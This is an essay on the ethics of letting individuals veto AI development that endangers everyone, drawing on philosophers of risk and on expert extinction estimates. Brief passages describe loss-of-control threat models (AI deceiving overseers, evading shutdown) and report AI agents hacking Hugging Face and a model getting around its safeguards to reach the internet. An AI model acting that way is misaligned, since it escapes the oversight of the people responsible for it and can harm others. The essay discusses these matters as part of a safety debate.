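# Whether one person's objection should be able to stop AI development that endangers everyone

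## The complaint that AI developers risk everyone's life without asking

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed human ability in most intellectual work. Many researchers think such systems could kill everyone, and some of the companies' leaders have said so too. Most of the public debate is about how large that danger is and how to reduce it. Some critics also complain that the companies never asked the people they are putting at risk. They think everyone whose life is at stake should have been able to refuse, and that a refusal should have carried some weight. Moral philosophers have mostly rejected giving individuals the power to block risky actions, because almost everything people do endangers someone.

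In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström illustrates the complaint with a taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with two close family members when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four of them. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5 in August 2025. Altman was also weighing a hoped-for benefit against a chance of disaster, but unlike the driver, he had asked few or none of the eight billion people concerned.

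Häggström lists two other differences. The passengers know the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable figure for AI, and both the possible gains and the possible losses are far larger with AI. He thinks all of this obliges Altman to show even more restraint than the driver. The missing permission does seem to call for more restraint, but it is less obvious that the larger stakes do. The taxi case is persuasive largely because five minutes is worth so little. A passenger who was bleeding to death, with the hospital across the canal, might tell the driver to jump, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building AI to risky surgery for much the same reason. The case better supports a narrower point, that once a passenger has refused, the driver cannot go ahead just because he likes the odds himself.

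The first nuclear test, in July 1945, is a precedent for taking such a chance with everyone. Before the test, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and thought ignition very unlikely, though their 1946 report still ended by calling for more work. The atmosphere could not in fact have ignited, but Häggström points out that the people in charge did not know that for certain when they set off the bomb, and since the project was secret, the public had no say.

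Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and author of a standard textbook on AI, blames governments. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he told the news agency AFP that letting private firms "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" was "a total dereliction of duty", as Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*. Russell believes that each chief executive would like to stop but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove the executive. He therefore holds world leaders responsible, because they can act together, according to the AFP story in Courthouse News, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*.

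So far this complaint is about protection, not permission. Another version of the remark, which is better known than its source, adds permission. TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*, an online summary, quotes him as saying that the companies are playing Russian roulette with everyone "without our permission". The summary appears to draw on his interview for the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, not the New Delhi statement, and a summary is weaker evidence of his exact words than a recording. The addition matters because good regulation would answer the complaint about protection but would not by itself answer the one about permission, since a government can also regulate a risk without asking anyone.

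### What people fear, and how likely they think it is

The catastrophe in question is usually a loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, uses the term for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. For that to happen, the systems would need the ability to undermine human control, for instance by deceiving their overseers, carrying out long plans and evading shutdown. They would also need a tendency to use that ability, which could arise by accident because developers cannot fully predict what behaviour a model will acquire in training. And people would have to give the systems access to things like power grids, cloud computing or money, where they could do damage. David Krueger, who heads a nonprofit concerned with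 such risks, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), that people are already handing over more and more decisions to AI, including whom to kill in war. The worst outcomes would be human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, both called "existential catastrophes".

Bengio and colleagues give no probability for these outcomes. They write that some experts find them implausible and others think them likely enough to deserve attention, so the risk has an uncertain likelihood and a potentially extreme severity. They also judged that AI systems at the time lacked the necessary abilities, but their evidence ends before December 2025. In the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked another company, Hugging Face, to solve a problem. The attack was nowhere near a catastrophe for humanity, but Dario Amodei,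 the chief executive of Anthropic, warned afterwards that a more capable swarm might take over large parts of the internet within six to twelve months, as Rai recounts in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*.

The heads of the companies have spoken openly about the danger for years. In interviews in 2023, Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us" and Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25%; Häggström cites both. In May of that year, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence calling for the reduction of that risk to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". People often drop the uncertainty when they repeat such figures. TeamDay's summary, for example, gives Amodei's estimate as 25%, the top of his range.

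Amodei has lately declined to put a number on the risk. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. When CNN asked Amodei about this, he said he agreed with Coxon "much more" than he disagreed, but objected that a single percentage makes the risk sound like "a roll of the dice". According to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, he thinks the chance of disaster is very low if the industry and governments take the right path, and possibly higher than the figures in circulation if they take the wrong one. A risk that depends on the companies' choices, unlike the risk of an earthquake, is something they do to people, which makes it easier to complain to them.

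Anthropic repeated the warning to investors when it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. It wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies going public commonly list many risks, so the filing is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic played the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

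Some researchers do give numbers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (work on making AI systems do what their makers intend) at Anthropic, publicly replied to Coxon that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%. He added that current models pose a low risk and that he worries about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arising once AI systems improve themselves, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent the methods behind modern AI, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but said that nobody knows how to estimate it, in an interview quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no percentage but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible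 loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. These are personal judgements, and several researchers may have chosen 10% partly because it is a round number.

The sceptics have different reasons. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks talk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. He regards centralised control of AI as the biggest danger because most of the information people receive will come through AI. *The AI Regulation Debate*, broadcast in Washington State by TVW in November 2026, presented his view alongside that of Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects superintelligence built with present methods to go catastrophically wrong. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that nobody can prove or disprove the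 forecasts. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that making a working pathogen takes the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and that an attempt would probably fail. Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, suspected that some of the September warnings were marketing by companies about to sell shares.

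Khlaaf's objection is a reason to doubt the precision of the numbers, but it is equally a reason to doubt a confident claim that the risk is tiny. Xing's objection concerns one of several routes to extinction that the worried researchers describe. Hall's explanation fits the timing in 2026 better than it fits the statements of 2023, though a warning that one's product might end the world could have been advertising then too. None of this establishes that the risk is large. The argument over vetoes therefore matters only if the chance of catastrophe is not negligible, and a reader who sides with LeCun can treat it as hypothetical.

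People also differ over what counts as negligible. Häggström would not object to a maneuver, or a model, with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing everyone it could reach, since crossing a street is riskier. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept for the sake of AI. He set his own at 2%, because AI might also save humanity from other threats. Häggström puts his far below the present risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages. He also warns that if every new model carried an independent 2% chance of ending the world, the probability of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or a little under one half. It therefore matters whether people are asked about a single release or the whole course of development. Whatever level of risk a company accepts, it imposes that level both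 on Aaronson and on people who would accept none.

### What a veto over AI would be

Risk imposition means doing something that exposes another person to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm happens. A driver who jumps the bridge without asking his passengers has imposed a risk on them even if he lands safely. Similarly, humanity survived the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, but the release may still have imposed a risk.

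Consent is a person's free and informed agreement to something that would otherwise wrong them. A patient consents to an operation when she understands what may go wrong and could refuse. People who use a chatbot have not agreed in this sense to a chance of extinction, and people who have never used one face the same risk. Collective consent differs from individual consent because a majority, or a government it elected, agrees on behalf of everyone, including those who voted against.

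An individual veto is one affected person's power to make an action morally impermissible by refusing consent. Anyone who goes ahead anyway does wrong, whether or not a court would stop them. If an action needs the consent of each person it endangers, each of those people has a veto.

Häggström recognizes this consequence but does not accept it. He cites a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Giving everyone a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people, and with it the technical progress that has made societies rich. Giving people anything less would not amount to informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent does not suit engineering on this scale. He asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. The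 taxi case alone suggests a stronger requirement, because a single refusal seems to be enough there.

Much depends on how strong a veto would be, and people who want "something like a veto" over AI could mean at least three things. An absolute veto is one that no benefit to others can override. Most people think a woman has such a veto over her own kidneys, so if she refuses to donate one, no surgeon may take it, even to save a stranger's life. An absolute veto over AI would let one person in eight billion forbid it permanently, whatever diseases it might cure.

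A defeasible veto stands unless those overriding it meet a specified and demanding standard of justification. A homeowner may keep strangers out for any reason or none, but firefighters may break down the door to stop a fire from spreading to the neighbours. The firefighters must point to a particular kind of emergency, and not just show that entering would be useful. A defeasible veto over AI development would require developers to meet a standard of this kind before overriding an objection. Its effect would depend heavily on what the standard was and who judged whether developers had met it.

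A suspensive veto only delays an action until the objection is met. On a building site, a worker who sees a loose load may stop the crane until the crew has secured it. Someone could likewise demand that nobody build superintelligence until its makers can show how they would keep control of it. Amodei's distinction between right and wrong paths allows for this objection, because someone can oppose the companies' current path without opposing AI permanently.

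Do the usual reasons for denying individuals a veto over risk still apply when the risk is that advanced AI kills everyone? If they don't, and one opponent can veto building AI, can a person who might die of a disease that AI could have cured veto stopping its development?

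## Why most ethicists deny individuals a veto over risk

Suppose a man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, aims at his sleeping neighbour's head and pulls the trigger. The gun does not go off, and the neighbour never learns what happened. Martin Smith's *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024) starts from a case like this. The neighbour has suffered no harm, but most people would say that the man violated his rights. A bystander could have used force to stop the man, the state could punish him, and no amount of fun could justify what he did. People therefore seem to have a right against the risk of harm as well as against harm itself. Such a right would include a veto, because others could expose a person to a risk only if that person agreed.

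Imposing a risk on someone seems to wrong them even if no harm follows, though the reason is less obvious. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry has argued that a risk is not itself a harm, because it reflects our ignorance. If a toxin in a factory makes a quarter of the workers ill, each worker either has the trait that makes the toxin dangerous or lacks it, and the "25% risk" does him no further harm. Perry still thinks that imposing a risk can violate someone's rights. Klaus Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* (2012) argues that this is because people have to act on what they can reasonably know. Someone who points a pistol at a friend and pulls the trigger without checking whether it is loaded does wrong even if the magazine turns out to be empty. That seems correct, and it means a company that had endangered everyone could not defend itself merely by pointing out that everyone survived.

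### The problem of paralysis

A right against all imposed risk would forbid nearly every ordinary activity, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of paralysis. For example, Smith puts the chance that making toast will start a fire and kill the person next door at around one in billions, and that person plainly has no right to forbid it.

A woman driving to work might pass 500 people. Her brakes could fail near any of them, or one of them could step into the road while she is looking in the mirror. If each had a strict right against any risk from her, she would need 500 permissions before she set out, and she could not ask for them because she does not know who will be on the street that morning. A single refusal would keep her at home. Taking the bus would not help, since its driver would need the same permissions, and a pilot would need the agreement of everyone living under the flight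 path. Some people would refuse only to sell their agreement at a high price. Those who refused out of real fear would gain little, because others could also forbid their journeys and the ambulance they might need one day.

Samuel Scheffler raised this difficulty in a 1985 essay on consent and risky activity, one of several works Steigleder cites for it. Steigleder adds that a complete ban would itself violate rights. People put at risk by others also want to do risky things themselves, so a rule that always sided with the person at risk would leave everyone with equal rights but very little freedom.

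In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick treated a person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent. This view seems to support a veto, but Nozick admitted that risk was a serious problem for it. He could not say how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before imposing that risk is itself a violation.

He considered multiplying the probability of the harm by its size and setting a limit on the result, so that an action would violate a person's rights if

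probability × harm ≥ *v*.

The threshold *v* might be set at the smallest harm that would violate someone's rights if it were certain. But in Nozick's tradition, stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so no harm is too small to count. If *v* were one cent and losing a life were as bad as losing ten million dollars, the limit on imposing a risk of death would be one in a billion, and even making toast might carry a risk close to that. A higher limit would permit more but would look arbitrary. Nozick thought a better theory might draw the line by something other than probability, but said that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory one.

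He also saw that small risks add up. A person might have good reason to fear a thousand risky activities together, even if none is worth fearing alone. Forbidding all of them would be stricter than necessary, since stopping only some would make people safe enough. But someone would have to choose which activities continue, perhaps allowing mines and railways because they are valuable while banning a game of Russian roulette that is no more dangerous to a passer-by. People with individual vetoes could not make that choice, because each would be deciding separately about each activity.

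### Two attempts to save the right

The philosopher Sune Holm has examined two ways of keeping a right against risk without forbidding ordinary activities. One is to limit the right to risks above some probability. The other is to let people infringe the right if they compensate those whose rights they infringe.

A risk threshold would permit making toast and forbid ordinary Russian roulette, but Smith describes two cases in which it gives the wrong answer. In one, a man takes 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, loads one chamber of one of them, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires at his neighbour. The chance of killing the neighbour is one in 600,000, so a threshold of one in 500,000 would permit the shot. Even so, the neighbour could rightly defend himself, and the man's enjoyment is still no excuse.

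In the other case, which Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour or in a river that flows past a million people. The pond would expose the neighbour to a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, and the river would expose each person downstream to a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between those two figures, only dumping in the pond violates a right, so the man should apparently choose the river. But if the million risks are independent, the chance that at least one person is harmed is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Under a threshold for each individual, someone can therefore avoid violating any right by spreading a danger over more people.

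McCarthy suggests that the roulette player, unlike the toast maker, intends to impose a risk, and Holm defends a similar explanation based on the person's reasons for acting. This would help AI companies, since they do not want to endanger anyone. Smith responds by imagining a man with a broken toaster whose friend offers to make him toast if he will play the 100,000-revolver game on his neighbour. The man only wants breakfast, but he is hardly better than someone who plays for the thrill. Smith concludes that being willing to endanger someone for a trivial reward is nearly as bad as wanting to endanger them.

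Smith would rather revise the notion of risk than the notion of a right. He distinguishes how probable a harm is from how far things would have to depart from normal for it to happen. If a toaster burns down the house next door, something has gone wrong that needs explaining, but a loaded revolver can fire without anything going wrong. The distinction matches most people's reactions to the two cases. It would be harder to apply to advanced AI, because nobody has enough experience with such systems to say what behaviour is normal for them.

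As Smith reports it, McCarthy argues in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997) that every imposed risk, however small, infringes a right, but that people may sometimes infringe rights. Their reason must sufficiently outweigh the burden on the person who holds the right. For example, someone who suddenly falls ill may take another person's drug without asking if there is no time to ask and the drug will save his life. McCarthy adds that at least some people who harm others by exposing them to a risk owe them compensation.

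This avoids the need for a threshold, but if a reason as trivial as making toast can justify infringing the neighbours' rights, those rights must be very weak. Philosophers call this the "cheapening of rights". It also matters whom the risk-taker has to compensate. If the driver owes something to everyone she endangers, she has to find all 500 people and work out a tiny sum for each, so the trip would not be worth taking. If she owes something only to the people she injures, the scheme is manageable, but a victim who dies gets nothing.

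Holm concludes that McCarthy's proposal brings back the problem of paralysis. He thinks this problem looks fatal to a right against risk unless someone can adequately explain where the threshold lies.

### Steigleder's case for a limited right

Steigleder wrote four years before Holm and was more hopeful. He holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed by others to relevant harm without sufficient reason, and a right, within limits, to do things that impose risks on others. He gives priority to the first right because the person who acts can choose whether to act, while the person at risk has no such choice. In his view, whoever imposes a risk must therefore justify it.

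Some risks need no special justification because a general ban would restrict people's freedom too much. Steigleder includes risks of unlikely harms that are minor or that money can put right. A woman may drink coffee while reading a borrowed book if she is careful and can afford to replace it, but not if it is a first edition with the author's dedication to the owner's grandfather. He also includes some dangers to life, provided that the person who creates the danger can control it well enough to be confident that nobody will be hurt. He defends driving on this basis, though a driver who stops paying attention loses the permission. He points out that philosophers who instead defend driving by saying that drivers endanger one another equally leave out pedestrians who never drive.

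Steigleder generally forbids the remaining risks, including any that could harm a great many people at once, even if they look controllable. Someone may impose such a risk only for one of three kinds of reason. The first is that the people at risk have given informed and voluntary consent. The second is that the risk is needed in an emergency to protect a more important right. Steigleder is cautious here, and would let a parent rushing an injured child to hospital break the speed limit only while still in control of the car. The third covers lasting practices, such as the technologies that heat homes and keep food fresh. These may continue if they protect people from greater dangers, leave every affected person's rights better protected overall, and come with help from society for those they injure. Improving some people's opportunities is not enough to justify endangering others.

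He would accept somewhat excessive precautions against catastrophic risks, unless the precautions themselves carried a catastrophic risk. On this view, nobody has an absolute veto over AI, but if the chance of catastrophe is real, its developers would have to show sufficient reason to continue.

It is unclear whether this solves the problem, since a careful driver can still kill someone when a tyre bursts. Steigleder says that the driver controls the danger "sufficiently", which seems to rely on the kind of threshold that Holm wants someone to explain. He admits that his criteria are partly vague and says that no ethics of risk can give a precise answer to every question. His reply is partly fair, because people can tell a scratch from a broken leg without knowing exactly where minor injuries end, and they can likewise see that toast is far less risky than Russian roulette. The problem of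 paralysis defeats a veto over every risk, however small. A veto over only a few very grave risks avoids the problem if someone can describe those risks without including most of ordinary life.

### Why the patient's veto does not carry over

In medicine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the consent requirement gives a veto to a single non-expert, the patient or research participant. Several writers have tried to extend this requirement to people affected by engineering projects, land use and business decisions. Hansson, whose dilemma Häggström borrowed, thinks they have failed and gives three main reasons.

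One reason is that nobody can identify the affected people precisely enough. A surgeon knows whom she will operate on, but the builder of a chemical plant cannot list everyone a leak might reach, and some of them may not have moved to the area yet. Hansson also thinks it unrealistic to give each affected person a veto, for much the same reason that a driver cannot wait for permission from 500 people.

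Hansson puts most weight on the remaining objection, that consent comes too late. People asked for their consent can only accept or refuse a proposal that somebody else has already prepared. If a council asks residents to consent to a waste incinerator, they can say yes or no, but they have had no chance to suggest another site or a recycling scheme. He wants the public to take part in the whole decision, including working out the alternatives. A veto would let each resident stop the incinerator, but it would not give the town any say in what to build instead.

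Hansson does accept informed consent between a company and individuals it deals with separately, such as employees and customers. One could go further and argue that a person's power over a shared decision should grow with what she stands to lose. If a dam would flood one family's home and spoil everyone else's view, the family should have more say than the others and might even have a veto. This argument weakens the claim that vetoes never suit collective decisions, but it does not justify a veto for everyone who is even slightly affected.

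Lotte Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, compares the two settings in more detail. Patients rarely question the aim of medicine, since they want to get well, but new technology has many aims, and people dispute them. Opponents of new mobile-phone masts, for example, complained that the masts served only luxury and "addicted consumers", because the old ones were good enough for messages. Researchers also test medicines under controlled conditions, and doctors prescribe them for defined uses. The risks of other products are less certain because companies usually release them into a society that nobody controls.

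Asveld concludes that people affected by a technology should have a fuller consent procedure than patients do, covering whether they need the technology at all, but that each individual should have less authority than a patient to decide the outcome. Doubts about a technology's aims and risks are good reasons for more discussion, but they do not seem to justify giving individuals less power, and could even support giving them more. The case against the individual veto therefore has to rest mainly on the number of people involved and the conflicts between them.

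### What ethicists offer in place of a veto

Most ethicists who reject the veto still want a rule that benefits each person at risk in some way. They don't think a risk is acceptable whenever its total benefits exceed its total harms, because that rule could justify a game of Russian roulette if enough people enjoyed watching, or putting all the danger on a few people for a small gain to many.

Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A pedestrian has never agreed to the risk that drivers impose on him, but traffic also brings him food, buses and ambulances. If he gains from this system and bears no more than a fair share of its dangers, he cannot complain that each driver didn't ask his permission. Someone who bore the dangers of a system and got nothing out of it would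 still have an objection, however much others gained.

Much of this idea's appeal comes from reciprocal risks, which people impose on one another in roughly equal measure. The legal scholar Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to a pool of such risks, in which each person may impose a normal risk of death on others and accepts the same from them. Nozick saw the pool as a second-best option, to be considered if paying people for each risk proved impractical. He thought it would be constantly unfair in small ways and seriously unfair to some groups. A child who dies on the road, for instance, has borne the risk without a comparable benefit from being allowed to impose risks on others. Steigleder doubts that anyone can tell whether the many different risks people impose on one another balance out.

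The benefits of a system may also not excuse everything that people do within it. A man who drives around at midnight because he is bored endangers others for almost no benefit, and the fact that ambulances also use the roads does not obviously justify his trip. A defender of Hansson's rule could answer that requiring drivers to justify every journey would make the system worse for everyone, including pedestrians.

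Nozick's own alternative is full compensation, which leaves the victim no worse off than before. Harms that allow this are compensable. But he did not think that people may do whatever they can pay for. Suppose a stranger tells someone that he may break her arm next month and will give her $2,000 if he does. Even if she thinks that is a fair price, she will spend the month afraid. If the law allowed this, people would live in fear, including those who were never attacked and so never paid. Nozick also objected that the attacker would set the price, when the victim might have bargained for more.

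For these reasons he allowed people to cross a boundary without prior consent only when asking would be impossible or very costly and the action would not spread this kind of fear. He then considered whether the risk-taker should pay everyone exposed to the risk or only those who suffer harm. Paying everyone would be fairer but enormously expensive to administer. Death was the hardest case for him, since the victim cannot collect the money. He suggested that people could sell a company the right to the payment due if someone killed them, and so enjoy some of it while alive. Because his rule requires compensation, it in effect forbids injuries that cannot be compensated.

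Nozick also thought that people who forbid a risky activity can owe compensation to those they stop. An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone, and a ban would seriously disadvantage him in a society built around cars. Those who forbid him to drive for their own safety should therefore make up for the disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis. They owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer who has to give up an unusually dangerous process but has other ways to make a profit. Nozick conceded that this depends on how one describes the activity, since Russian roulette is also a way of having fun and the dangerous process a way of earning a living. The same difficulty would arise with AI development, which can be described as an ordinary business or as a very unusual gamble.

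The objections to a veto, and the rules that ethicists offer in its place, depend on four conditions:

1. Mutual exposure. The problem of paralysis arises because people who forbid a risk would also have to give up similar risks that they impose on others. Fried's pool depends on this condition too.
2. Mutual benefit. Hansson's fair system has to work to the advantage of each person it endangers, and Steigleder's lasting practices have to leave each person's rights better protected.
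3. Possible compensation. Nozick's permission to cross a boundary requires a harm that payment can make good, a victim who can receive the payment and someone able to pay it.
4. An unidentifiable group. Hansson's point about whom to ask, and Nozick's excuse for not asking beforehand, apply when nobody can tell in advance who will be at risk, or when finding out would cost too much.

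## Risks imposed by a few and not returned

The woman who drives to work past 500 people becomes a pedestrian when she goes out for lunch. She and the people around her put up with each other's driving. The argument from paralysis relies on this exchange, so it is much weaker against someone who objects to a danger they will never create.

The American legal scholar George Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, based an account of accident law on this difference. Two pilots flying in the same area expose each other to about the same risk of a collision, as two drivers on the same road do. Fletcher calls such risks reciprocal and thinks people have to bear them without compensation, as long as everyone takes ordinary care. A pilot also exposes the people in the houses below to the risk of a crash, but they don't endanger the pilot, so this risk is non-reciprocal. If the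 plane hits a house, the owner can claim compensation even from a careful pilot, because the risk was "greater in degree and different in order" from any the owner imposed in return.

Whether a risk is reciprocal depends on what the neighbours do. In an English case that Fletcher discusses, a man built a reservoir, and the water broke through an abandoned shaft and flooded a nearby coal mine. The courts made him pay, although he had built it lawfully and his contractors, not he, had been careless. Fletcher thinks the courts would have decided differently in textile country, where many mill owners kept reservoirs and each could have flooded the others.

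The miners could have forbidden reservoirs near their pits and lost little freedom themselves, because they had no wish to build any. Similarly, someone who forbids companies to train ever more capable AI gives up only her own freedom to train it, which she would never have used. She may also lose benefits such as new medicines, but that is a different objection from the one that vetoes would paralyze everyone. Unlike a ban on all risk, a rule against building superintelligence would leave nearly everyone's daily life unchanged.

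People do not gain a veto over a risk just because they don't return it. Few people fly planes, blast rock or spray crops from the air, but almost everyone depends on those who do. If each person could forbid any risk she does not return, one homeowner under a flight path could ground the planes, and another near a quarry could close it. Such vetoes would shut down one profession after another. Fletcher thinks society may often need to distribute risk unequally, so he gives the homeowner a right to payment after a crash but no right to stop the flights. The lack of reciprocity therefore removes one reason for denying people a veto over AI, but something else about the risk would have to justify the veto.

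One might also doubt that reciprocity is what matters. Perhaps the airline should pay because it was better able to prevent the crash or because it makes money from flying. In *Distributive and Corrective Justice*, the legal scholar Keating (2000) argues that fairness in accident law is largely about sharing both the burdens and the benefits of risky activities. With AI, the ability to prevent harm supports the same conclusion as reciprocity, since a company can stop training a model but a member of the public cannot avoid the risk. The benefits are harder to assess because many people besides the developers may gain.

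### How few can build frontier AI

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems at a given time, takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a worldwide halt, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, they estimate that the next developer would probably need a couple of years. These figures are rough, but they suggest that nobody outside those two countries is close.

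The companies at or near the frontier include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, Meta and a few Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. The list would be slightly longer or shorter depending on where one drew the line, but still tiny compared with the world's eight billion people. Cost helps to keep it short. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026.

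These companies may be imposing risks on the public that the public has little ability to impose on them. A customer who cancels her subscription is just as exposed as before. Citizens can vote for stricter laws, but most of the people at risk live outside the United States and China and cannot vote in either.

Someone who suffers harm can sue. Several lawyers want to make that easier by holding AI developers strictly liable, so that they would have to pay even if they had been careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Blasting and wild animals are among the examples that Fletcher explains by non-reciprocal risk. But little regulation applies to these models before release, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Ketan Ramakrishnan. Society also relies heavily on the developers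 to discover the dangers. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits are inadequate and that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to investigate beforehand. Outsiders currently find it hard even to check companies' safety claims, because many companies reveal too little about their testing, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025).

By Fletcher's test, the risk from frontier AI looks clearly non-reciprocal. Defenders of the companies could still object that the developers would die too, that the public takes part by using the products, or that each company adds little to a danger its rivals would create anyway.

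### If the developers would die too

An AI that killed everyone would kill the people who built it and their children. The companies are therefore unlike a factory owner who lives upwind of his own chimney. They have a strong motive to be careful, and they are not trading other people's lives for their own safety.

But risks are reciprocal only when people impose them on each other, and sharing a danger is not enough. Häggström's taxi driver would also die if he missed the far side of the bridge, but his passengers still have a complaint, because he is endangering them and they are doing nothing comparable to him. If his own exposure answered that complaint, a drunk driver could defend himself by pointing out that he was in the car too.

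The driver's willingness to take the chance is also weak evidence that the passengers should, since he may be unusually bold or have more to gain from arriving on time. The developers also stand to gain money, fame and a place in history that most people at risk will never have. Häggström suspects that a "we can handle it" culture also keeps the companies going. If he is right, the fear of death protects the public less than it would with more cautious people in charge, because people who are sure they can handle the danger do not expect to die.

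### If the public takes part

Hundreds of millions of people use AI products, and their subscriptions help pay for the next model. Perhaps they are more like drivers, who impose risks on each other, than like homeowners under a flight path, who bear a risk they don't impose.

Customers' payments link them to the risk, but only slightly. If one user among 300 million cancels, the company trains the same model on the same day. A company has a weaker claim that its contribution is small, because there are only a handful of companies and, unlike a user, each decides what to train and when. Even if paying customers did lose their right to complain, people who have never used a chatbot would keep theirs, and under an individual veto one such person's objection would be enough to stop development.

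Using a product is not consent to the danger either. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), which is about the use of personal data, describes traditional consent as assuming specificity, foreseeability and reversibility, and treats clicking "I agree" as too little. A student who accepts a chatbot's terms to get help with an essay has not agreed to anything specific about superintelligence, and may not know that anyone is trying to build it.

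A person who refuses to use AI is still exposed to the danger it poses. Someone who boards a bus arguably accepts the ordinary risks of bus travel, because she could have avoided them by walking. If the bus company put her at the same risk whether or not she boarded, her decision to ride would not show whether she accepted it. Similarly, someone who expects AI to endanger her whether or not she uses it may reasonably use it for help with an essay.

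Users gain something, which counts in the companies' favour under Hansson's rule about fair systems of risk-taking. But a useful chatbot satisfies that rule only if its value to each person outweighs her share of the danger, and people disagree about how large that danger is.

### If rivals would build it anyway

Many people in the industry believe that stopping alone would achieve nothing. Scher and colleagues report that Musk has indicated he joined the race because he thought it would happen without him. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI development.

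How much risk a company adds depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, about 9.6%. If one company withdraws, it falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, about 7.8%, so withdrawal removes almost all of that company's 2%. But if the danger comes only from the first superintelligence, and a rival would build a similar one six months later, withdrawal may achieve little beyond a six-month delay. The objection is strong only if something like this second case holds.

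Two recent pauses show that companies can at least slow down, though neither shows that a company could stop for years. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet, and said that it lost ground to competitors as a result, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. On 30 November Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for its competitors, but kept smaller research projects going, which made up for some of the delay. Its shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, so investors were apparently not alarmed, though UA.News notes that a broker recommended the shares and an important index added them the same day.

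Besides claiming that its rivals would build the technology anyway, a company may say that it is more careful than they are, so everyone is safer if it stays in front. The second argument is better, since a reluctant driver who takes the wheel from a drunk one may be doing the passengers a favour. But founders have often relied on it, as Häggström recounts. DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. At most one of the four can be the most careful, and each new company gave the others another competitor to fear.

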